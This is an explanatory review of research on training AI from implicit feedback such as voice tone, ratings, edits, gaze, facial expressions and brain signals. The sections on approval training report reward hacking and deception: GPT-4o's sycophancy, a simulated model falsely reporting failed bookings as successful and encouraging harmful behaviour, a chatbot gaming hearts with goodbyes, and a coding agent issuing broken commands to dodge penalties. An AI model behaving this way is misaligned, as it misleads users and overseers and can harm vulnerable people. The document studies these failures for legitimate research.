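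Three of the systems evidently detected the tone. When the researchers played them the opening clips and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, they answered yes far more often for the emotional versions than for the neutral ones. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, was unreliable. It called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 trials and the sarcastic one in only 4.

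When the systems were told not to rely on words alone if the voice suggested a problem, they improved in one scenario, escalating 15 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice while still approving most of the calm ones. They mentioned the crying person's distress more often but still ended 19 of the 20 calls. They refused only one of the 20 sarcastic volunteers. The recruiter's basic instructions had already said to check whether a caller's agreement matched their real willingness, so a missing instruction cannot fully explain the results.

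The experiment is small, with synthetic voices and a single opening clip for each delivery. Five listeners confirmed that they could hear the emotions, but no human dispatchers or bank staff handled the same calls, so the experiment doesn't show how often trained people would have acted differently. The dispatcher's instructions also described the call as short and routine, which may have made the systems more likely to end it. Still, four systems from three companies made the same mistakes almost every time.

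Safety training on text may not fully carry over to speech, so a model can refuse requests less reliably when someone speaks them than when someone types them.

A supervisor who reads only the transcript of such a call would see a polite customer and a reasonable decision. Bartelds and colleagues therefore recommend tests in which the speaker's words and delivery conflict, with separate checks of what a system perceives and what it does. The same problem could affect spoken feedback. If a user says "great job" sarcastically and the software keeps only the words, it will record a complaint as praise.

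## What can be learned from ratings, mouse movements and gaze in everyday use?

A thumbs-up is easier to interpret than tone of voice, but few people give one. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give such explicit feedback at 1–3% and notes that these users often hold extreme opinions. Developers can collect far more implicit feedback from what other users do anyway, such as rephrasing a request, copying an answer or scrolling through it, but this feedback is harder to interpret.

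### How thumbs ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A new signal can weaken an old one because the result depends on their relative weights. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. The frank answer wins by 0.2 points if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but loses by 0.2 points if they are 0.7 and 0.3.

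OpenAI believes something like this happened, and that the update weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI does not say how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the update's sycophancy. In small trials with real users, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Automatic tests also looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to expose a model that wins approval by flattery, because the test has the same bias as the training signal.

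OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

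### What else happens when models train on approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how serious the problem could become. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by language models. When a booking tool failed and the simulated user could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. It did so even when only 2% of users were susceptible, while treating the rest normally.

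Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent this. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing unusual. However, the researchers had written hints of gullibility into the susceptible users' backgrounds, so real susceptible users may be harder to identify.

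*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then tested training on approval with real users of Meta's chatbot. The researchers measured approval by the heart reaction, which people give to about 0.1% of messages. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, although this doesn't show that better answers brought them back. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it a different weight in each version of the chatbot. Each version then answered at least a million prompts.

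| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is barely significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation assumes the prompts are independent, even though one person may have sent several.

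The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbots, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. A signal can therefore work well for comparing models and still fail as a training target.

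### What a follow-up message reveals

A person's next message to an AI may contain praise, a complaint, a correction or just another question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations by hand. More than half contained feedback, most of it negative. When GPT-4o mini did the labelling, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

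Using praise as a training label can be dangerous. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and people praised the model for complying.

Users complain more often than they praise. Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, draws on 88,920 conversations. GPT-4 had found dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. DRIFT uses the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected answer for DPO. The model being trained, given the complaint, generates a new answer that serves as the preferred one.

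On WildBench, a test made from difficult real requests, DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that used praised answers as the preferred ones lowered it to 37.9. On AlpacaEval 2, another chatbot test, DRIFT raised the same model's win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%. But the length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, and it had already reached 42.1% after a warm-up on 491 pairs of answers. Much of the gain in the uncorrected win rate may therefore reflect longer answers.

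The content of a complaint does not always help either. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite disliked answers, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and trained two older models on the new answers. Using the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on a set of 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench. They suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

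Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. Suppose someone asks for only a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the person objects. The same model then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word if it had known about the objection in advance. The training signal for each word is

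log P(word, given the conversation and the follow-up) − log P(word, given the conversation alone)

A word whose probability falls from 60% to 20% gets a signal of −1.10, and training makes it less likely in similar situations. If the person changes the subject, the two probabilities are usually close, so the model barely changes.

Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9% and its instruction-following score from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. These conversations came from a collection selected for feedback, and with a random sample, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 gain shrank to 1.4 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

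### Copied answers, edits and code suggestions

Copying an answer usually means that it was useful, but not copying it says little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that people copy an answer only if they like it and also have a reason to copy it. If they like it with probability p and copy a liked answer with probability t, the probability that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

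p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose people like 70% of answers and copy only answers they like. If they copy half of the factual answers they like, they also like 54% of the factual answers they don't copy. In casual conversation, where they might copy only 5% of the answers they like, they like 69% of the answers they don't copy. A developer who labels every uncopied answer as disliked would mislabel more than half of them in both cases.

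ImplicitRM estimates, for each answer, what share of people like it and what share of those people copy it. Separating the two is difficult because the data show only how often people copy, which is the product of the two shares. A 30% copying rate could mean that 30% of people like the answer and all of them copy it, or that 60% like it and half of them copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that these estimates are correct. The researchers tested it on copying simulated from explicit ratings, so its performance on real copying is unknown.

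An edit is more informative because it shows what the person wanted instead. Developers can use the edited text as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Working with a writing assistant, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead inferred a person's preferences from edits and used those preferences to guide later answers, without retraining the main model.

Code editors collect clear decisions in large numbers. Cursor, an AI code editor, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

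0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a more elaborate version of this reward, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

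Even this signal depends on how software defines a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who spends 11 seconds checking a good suggestion before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it. Acceptance can mislead too, because people may delete the code a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the acceptance rate for its Copilot assistant rose by 12%, and the number of characters that people accepted and kept rose by 20%.

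Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on rewards derived from users' responses, and part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a live test the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, but give no margins of error.

They also found two loopholes. The system originally threw away examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. As with the goodbyes at Meta, these behaviours improved the agent's score without making it more useful. The engineers corrected the reward in both cases.

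### Tracking the mouse and the eyes

Many people read an answer and leave without copying, editing or replying. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tested whether how they read reveals what they prefer. Fifty-nine online workers asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had chosen. For 695 questions, they saw two answers side by side and picked the better one, and for the other 641 they rated a single answer. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the person was looking.

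The researchers turned these tracks into features, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of two answers people had picked. They then used the predictions to train eight small chatbots with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the chatbots' answers to 300 other questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column shows the average improvement in score after DPO.

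| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Improvement after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| All features | 60.7% | – |
| Selected features, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Selected features, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Selected features, with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The best-known figure, 64.2%, is probably too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including the questions they later used for testing. Some features may have been chosen because they happened to fit those questions. The model with all the features avoids this problem and still reached 60.7%, about 5 points better than text alone. The 3.5-point gap between the two models could come from removing useless features, from using the test questions to choose features, or from both. Choosing the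 features again within each training set would show how much each contributed.

Other parts of the design could also inflate the result. Because 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, the model may do worse with new users. Some features cover the time when people were marking their preferences. Mouse movement toward a rating button may reveal the choice, and ordinary browsing would not provide that clue.

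The most accurate predictions did not produce the best chatbots. The improvement of 0.35 came from the version without gaze, and adding gaze reduced it to 0.19. That is not clearly better than text alone, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers suspect that the model fitted noise in the webcam data.

The table also doesn't show that mouse tracks are better than clicks. The researchers trained on the predictions with a form of DPO that gives more weight to confident ones, but the workers' own choices came without confidence levels, so they used a different form for those. The leak is unlikely to explain the 0.35, because it would have made the predictions more like the workers' choices, and training on those choices improved the chatbots by only 0.11. In a check on 30 prompts, human judges also preferred the implicit-feedback version to the text-only one, but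 the version they judged used both mouse and gaze and was not the one that scored 0.35.

### Why the mouse matters more for long answers

Each answer appeared in its own box, and people had to move the mouse into the box to scroll through a long answer. Mouse position therefore matched where they were reading closely for medium and long answers but only weakly for short ones, which they could read with the mouse anywhere. The random forest relied more on gaze when answers were short.

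The chatbots trained without gaze improved by 0.22 points on short answers, 0.39 on medium ones and 0.43 on long ones. But text-only training also did better on long answers, so their advantage over it was largest for medium answers (0.36 points) and about 0.15 for short and long ones. Phones have no mouse, but scrolling could provide similar information.

Most chatbots show one answer at a time, which makes prediction harder. The researchers' model explained only about 5% of the variation in people's ratings of single answers. It did better at predicting whether someone preferred the current answer to the previous one, getting 62.9% right, again with features selected using all the data.

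### Laboratory and simulated gaze

Laboratory equipment can track eyes more precisely than a webcam. The OASST-ETC dataset contains recordings made with such equipment of people reading chatbot answers, but no mouse movements. It is better suited to studying how people read than to finding out what a company could learn from ordinary users.

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added predicted gaze data to a reward model without recording any readers. They used existing models to predict from the text how long people would look at each word and how often they would return to it, then gave the reward model these predictions along with the words. They report that this improved the reward model's accuracy by more than 10%.

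That gain cannot come from the reactions of the person judging the answer, because the predicted gaze would be the same whether that person loved or hated it. The predictions may instead help the reward model focus on the words that readers usually find important. The method is inexpensive and requires no eye tracking, but it doesn't test whether a particular person's gaze reveals a preference.

### Does long reading mean that people like an answer?

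Weak signals can be useful if there are enough of them. A prediction that is right 60.7% of the time removes about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about which of two answers a person prefers, while a perfectly reliable click removes 1 bit. If 2 people in 100 click, their clicks provide at most 2 bits, whereas predictions based on data from all 100 would provide about 3.3 bits if the prediction errors were independent.

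Lingering on an answer may not be a sign of approval, because people also read slowly when a text is confusing or difficult. Suppose readers like half of the answers they see, and linger on 60% of those they like and 40% of those they don't. Lingering then raises the probability that they like an answer from 50% to 60%. On a difficult subject, they might linger on 80% of both, and the probability would stay at 50%. If the answers they dislike are the confusing ones, they might linger on 70% of those and 50% of the ones they like, and lingering would lower the probability to 42%. A system that always treated lingering as approval would then reward confusing writing, and more data would increase its confidence without correcting the error.

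The mouse and gaze study relies on the assumption that people spend more time on answers they like. Its predictions were better than chance, so the assumption seems to hold on average for these workers and topics. But layout also affected reading time, since people read the left answer faster than the right one. The workers also knew they had to choose an answer and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, which nobody has to do in everyday use. Reassuringly, the chatbots trained without gaze wrote answers about 11% shorter than before DPO, so the training did not simply teach them to take up more of people's time.

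The study did not test whether people lingered because of confusion or difficulty, but its data could help to show this. The workers rated their knowledge of each topic before and after the conversation, and the researchers have not yet analysed those ratings. If people lingered mostly in conversations where they learned little, confusion would be a more likely explanation than interest. Researchers could test this more directly by asking a random sample of readers, just after they linger on a passage, whether they found it interesting, unclear or hard. Facial expressions might help to distinguish these reactions, but they need interpretation too.

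## Can brain signals and facial expressions serve as feedback?

People often smile, frown or shake their heads while watching a machine work, and their brain activity changes when they notice a mistake. Researchers have turned both kinds of reaction into rewards for training robots. The person doesn't have to click, type or speak, but software has to work out what the reaction means and what caused it.

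### Learning from faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it. A neural network learned to predict which of the three events had happened from the viewers' facial and head movements around that moment.

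The researchers tried the network live with ten new viewers. The taxi started with no information about which objects were good or bad and updated its estimates from each viewer's reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, it scored better than a taxi moving at random, though that is a weak baseline. In seven sessions, it ended up favouring estimates that led to the best behaviour.

Even people found the reactions hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three types of object by value, but only one did significantly better than chance. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, even when the person smiling has only the taxi to watch.

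Averaging scores across several people seems to help. Fourteen of the original viewers also watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling. Cui and colleagues adapted the network to score each of eight robot recordings by how positive the viewers looked. The average scores put the recordings in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

### Which action caused the reaction?

A reaction may come a moment after the action that caused it, when the robot is already doing something else. Working out which action deserves the credit or blame is called credit assignment. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with simulated people who approved when a robot in a maze moved closer to the goal and disapproved when it did not. Their feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. An algorithm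 that assumes no delay therefore links 70% of the feedback to the wrong move. Adding feedback to the reward under this assumption sped up learning when there was no delay, but with the delay it worked about as well as no feedback.

DQN-TAMER instead applies each piece of feedback to the last few moves. If a robot turns left into a dead end, goes forward and turns right, and then the person frowns, all three moves get some blame. Over many attempts, the left turn should get the most, because the other two moves will sometimes come before a smile. The method also learns to predict human feedback separately from the task's own reward. It relies on those predictions less over time, so the robot can keep improving after the person leaves.

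Arakawa and colleagues also demonstrated the method with a small robot car in a real maze. A camera system counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, sad, fearful, disgusted or contemptuous one as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. The demonstration did not include a comparison car that learned without this feedback, so it doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

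### How a brain response becomes a reward

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a change in brain activity that follows when a person notices an error. Electrodes on the scalp can pick it up by electroencephalography (EEG). In a review, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, describe its typical shape after someone makes a mistake in a choice task: a dip about 80 milliseconds after the error, then a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Turning this response into a reward takes four steps:

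1. A person watches a robot act while electrodes record their brain activity.
2. Software filters the recording and cuts out a short segment after each action.
3. A decoder estimates the probability p that the person noticed an error. It has learned to do this from earlier recordings in which the researchers knew when errors happened.
4. The training algorithm converts p into a number and adds it to the task's own reward.

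Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use this formula for the last step:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α = 0.3, an error probability of 80% subtracts 0.09 from the reward, a probability of 20% adds 0.09, and a probability of 50% changes nothing. Such small amounts can matter when the task itself rarely gives a reward. A robot arm that earns points only for delivering an object may otherwise try for hours without learning which of its movements were promising.

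### A live experiment

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used a brain signal, the error-related potential (ErrP), as a robot's only reward. People used hand gestures to tell the robot to move left, right or forward, and the robot had to learn what each gesture meant. It received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no ErrP after its move and 0 if the decoder found one. Seven people worked with a simulated robot and seven with a real one. The decoder ran live, with a balanced accuracy of 91% for the simulated robot and 90% for the real one, and the robot learned the gestures.

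The task made credit assignment easy because the robot performed one short action and then waited. It also had only three actions to choose from, so a single "wrong" ruled out a third of them.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of errors the decoder catches and the share of correct actions it doesn't flag. Suppose both are 90%. While the robot is still guessing, two thirds of its moves are wrong, and about 95% of the decoder's alarms are real. If the robot later makes mistakes only 11% of the time, about 53% of the alarms are real, and at 1%, only 8% are. The same decoder therefore becomes less useful as the robot improves, and would be a poor alarm for a system that rarely fails.

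### Recorded brain signals and simulated robots

Two robot studies from 2025 attempted a harder task, in which a simulated arm learned to carry an object past obstacles. No one watched the arm as it learned. In both studies, the researchers instead replayed existing EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different, real robot make mistakes.

The first study is *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025). Each person's decoder was trained only on data from the other 11 people, but accuracy was still mostly between 70% and 90%. The table shows how often the arm succeeded at each stage of training.

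| Reward | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for success, with penalties for collisions | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| The same, plus the brain signal | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| The same, plus a hand-written score for following a good path | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The brain signal's performance was 15 percentage points below that of the hand-written score at the end, though the researchers call the two comparable. They used a weight of 0.1 by default and also tried 0.4 and 0.7. Learning was fastest and final returns were best at 0.7.

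The follow-up study trained the arm for longer and found a different best weight.

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

When the brain signal was given a weight of 0.4 or more, the arm improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. The researchers suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 points, so the small differences between weights mean little. With a weight of 0.3, the arm learned faster than it did without the brain signal for nearly all 12 people's recordings.

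A more basic problem is that neither paper explains how the researchers matched the recorded brain responses to the simulated arm's moves. Without that match, the recordings can't guide the arm. If the researchers replayed an "error" segment whenever the arm made a bad move, then a programmed rule determined which moves were bad, and the recordings only added realistic noise. If they played the segments in order regardless of the arm's moves, the signal contained no information about those moves. The studies may show how much decoder error a learning algorithm can tolerate, but not that a person's brain taught a robot to avoid obstacles.

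Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, all in laboratories. Eight decoded the signals live and five afterwards. Average accuracy ranged from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 87.2%. In most studies, the researchers made the robot fail in 20% to 35% of trials, far more often than users would accept from a working product.

### Measuring blood oxygen with light

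Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal arrives 5 to 7 seconds late, by which time a robot arm may have made dozens of small movements.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* recorded brain signals from 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. Decoders distinguished good performance from bad with an average F1 score of 67%. This score combines the share of bad moments a decoder detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The score fell to 46% when the decoders had to distinguish three levels of performance.

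In 2026, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* used the robot recordings from 21 of these people to train a simulated arm. Nobody watched the arm live, but each brain signal was paired with a robot move that the person had seen or made, so the link between signal and action is much clearer than in the replayed ErrP studies.

The researchers tried adding the signal at three points in the learning algorithm. Adding it to the reward made almost no difference. Using it to prioritize some past attempts for study helped a little. Using it to adjust the Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how much reward will eventually follow each action, helped most. To check that the improvement came from the brain signal, they randomly corrupted the decoder's output. The more they corrupted it, the less adjusting the Q-values helped.

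The brain data helped only near the start of training. The decoders had also learned to recognise near-optimal moves rather than moves the viewer liked. If someone prefers a slow, careful robot to an efficient one, this training would teach the decoder to ignore that preference.

### Revising an image until the viewer seems satisfied

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG with a generative model. Ten healthy people each completed 130 trials in which they read a prompt, saw an AI-generated image and pressed a button to show whether they were satisfied. They then rated the image again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two answers differed.

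The best decoder identified satisfaction with 80.7% accuracy on data split evenly between satisfied and unsatisfied responses. This removes about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.03 for the mouse and gaze predictions in everyday browsing. Accuracy would probably be lower in normal use, because the study discarded the trials where people were unsure.

If the decoder estimated that the viewer was probably dissatisfied, a language model that can process images criticised the picture, rewrote the prompt and had the image generator make a new one, up to five times. Five people judged the results. The table shows the share of images they found satisfactory and their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

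| Image generator | Satisfied, first image | Satisfied, after the loop | Rating, first image | Rating, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 2.56 | 3.08 |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 2.62 | 2.91 |
| Wan2.2 | 33% | 65% | 3.34 | 3.81 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 3.31 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 3.67 | 4.16 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 55% | 92% | 3.64 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% | 4.13 | 4.23 |

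The gains are large, but the brain signal may not have caused them. EEG only determined whether to try again. The language model found the faults by comparing the image with the prompt, and it might have improved the images just as much without EEG. Testing this would require a comparison group in which the same number of revisions was assigned at random, or one in which the language model decided when to stop. An appendix also gives the success rate of the strongest generators as only 70–75%, which does not match the table.

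### Brain signals during a conversation

Decoding a response from EEG usually requires knowing exactly when to look for it, which is difficult in conversation. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) took decoders trained on simple exercises and tested them while people talked to an AI. Four men took part, two for each decoder.

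The first decoder measured mental workload. It learned to distinguish mental subtraction from rest, with accuracies of 68% and 81% for the two men. The men then spelled ten increasingly difficult words aloud for a voice assistant. Estimated workload rose over the session for both, but the trend was statistically significant for only one. Since the hardest words came last, tiredness could also have contributed.

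The second decoder was meant to detect agreement. The men watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target, and the decoder distinguished the two kinds of jump with accuracies of 67% and 64%. Next, an AI read out sentences with expected or unexpected endings, such as soup that tasted of "mold". The decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the important words. Mihić Zidar and colleagues suggest that a system would first have to identify the moments that matter. They also note that an unexpected word may not produce the same brain response as a cursor moving the wrong way. Even a reliable signal of surprise would not necessarily show disagreement, since a person can be surprised by an excellent answer.

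### Calibration, attention and missing detail

Brain signals differ between people, so a decoder often works better after training on data from its user. In the first fNIRS study, adding a little of a new person's data to decoders trained on other people raised their F1 score by 17% when they distinguished two levels of performance and by 41% when they distinguished three. The exercises for the conversation decoders took 8 or 9 minutes, which is reasonable for a device someone uses every day but long for someone who only wants to rate a few chatbot answers.

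The signal also depends on whether the person notices the fault. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, a 2025 study of robot-assisted surgical training, observers without medical training needed lights along the tissue to judge subtle faults, such as the wrong pressure. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which a demanding second task weakened ErrPs and another in which boredom did. A busy or bored supervisor may therefore give a weaker signal when the system makes a mistake.

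Even a perfectly decoded ErrP shows only that something seems wrong, not whether the robot picked the wrong cup or picked the right one too roughly. A second channel can supply the missing detail. In a drilling task covered by the review, an ErrP started the correction, and the person then used a hand gesture to show the robot which target to choose. ErrP detection was only about 54% accurate in the two people tested, but the robot ended up with the correct target 97.3% of the time, probably largely because of the gestures.

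### People who cannot speak or move

For most people, a click is faster and more accurate than any of these methods, but some people cannot click, type or speak. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* points out that face and gesture systems may exclude them too. Zhang and colleagues designed their image system with such users in mind, including people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away muscle control. Even a yes-or-no signal would let them accept an image or ask for another.

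They might also be willing to wait for a more reliable answer. If one reading is right 80.7% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues did not test anyone with ALS, and their decoder relied on a button press that such a person could not make. It analysed the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press. The researchers could check how much this matters by reanalysing their existing recordings with the window timed from when the image appeared.

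ErrPs might also help with navigation. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a simulated smart wheelchair that planned a new route when an ErrP suggested that the user had noticed it heading for an obstacle. In an offline analysis, detection was 78.6% accurate. In a later live study, users completed more of the task with ErrPs than with another EEG method that detects the brain's response to flickering lights. Some people who cannot use their hands can still control an eye tracker, so trials with the intended users should also compare brain signals with eye tracking.

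## How does the way a person guides a robot change what it learns?

A brain signal may reveal that a robot has made a mistake, but guiding its arm by hand can also show it the right movement. People teach robots by guiding the arm directly, steering it with a device, or taking over when it goes wrong. Software uses recordings of this guidance to train a policy, the program that chooses the robot's next movement from camera images and joint positions. The policy learns only from the recordings, which can differ from what the person did.

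### How a movement becomes training data

| Method | How software gets the robot's commands | What the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching (hand guidance) | The person moves the arm while its motors cancel its weight, and the robot then repeats the movement | Contact forces and the limits of the joints |
| Joystick or spacemouse | Pushing a stick or knob sets the direction and speed of the gripper | Only the device |
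| Virtual-reality (VR) controller | The gripper copies changes in the position and angle of a hand-held controller | Nothing from the robot |
| Hand gestures | A sensor tracks the bare hand, and the gripper copies it | Nothing from the robot |
| Leader arm | The person moves a second arm, and the robot copies it | The leader arm's joint limits, and contact forces if its motors reproduce them |

A spacemouse is a knob that lets a person control a robot's movement and rotation in all directions with one hand. People using a VR controller or gestures can disconnect from the robot, move their hand back to a comfortable position and reconnect, much like lifting a computer mouse off the desk.

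After a person guides a robot by hand, the robot has to repeat the movement on its own, because hand guidance records positions and a policy has to learn commands. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had the robot repeat each movement and recorded the difference between its current position and the next one as the command. The repetition also produces camera images without the person's hand in them.

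Guiding a robot by hand works well until the robot has to press on something. *HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wiping a whiteboard. The eraser stops at the surface, but the position the robot is commanded to reach lies behind it, and the distance between the two largely determines how hard the eraser presses. A hand-guided recording contains only the position at the surface, so a robot that repeats it may touch the board without pressing.

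### Which method trained the best policies?

Li and colleagues asked one person to record 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks with each of three methods (hand guidance, VR controller and spacemouse). The person had used none of the methods before, practised equally with each, and switched methods every ten demonstrations. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set of 100 demonstrations and tested it 20 times, with half of the tests in situations unlike those in the training data.

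Hand guidance gave by far the best policy for opening a drawer. It also gave the best policy for turning a glass upside down, which succeeded 70% of the time. It did worse than the other methods at pressing the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle. The robot's first repetition failed at this task, so the researchers adjusted the commands to make up for the missing force. The second repetition worked, but its jerky commands made poor training examples.

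Two measures of demonstration quality help to explain the results. Action consistency is how similar the recorded actions are when the robot is in similar states. The researchers measured its opposite, action variance, by comparing each action with the average action in the most similar arm positions:

action variance = average of (action − average action in similar positions)²

Suppose two demonstrations reach the same position in front of an obstacle, then one moves 2 cm left and the other 2 cm right. The variance of these movements is 4 cm², and a policy that averaged them would drive straight into the obstacle. If both move left, by 1.9 and 2.1 cm, the variance is only 0.01 cm².

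State diversity is how widely the demonstrations spread over different positions, and the researchers estimated it from the variance of those positions. Diverse demonstrations can help a robot that drifts off its usual path. Hand guidance produced more consistent actions in the drawer and glass tasks, while demonstrations with the VR controller and spacemouse covered more varied positions.

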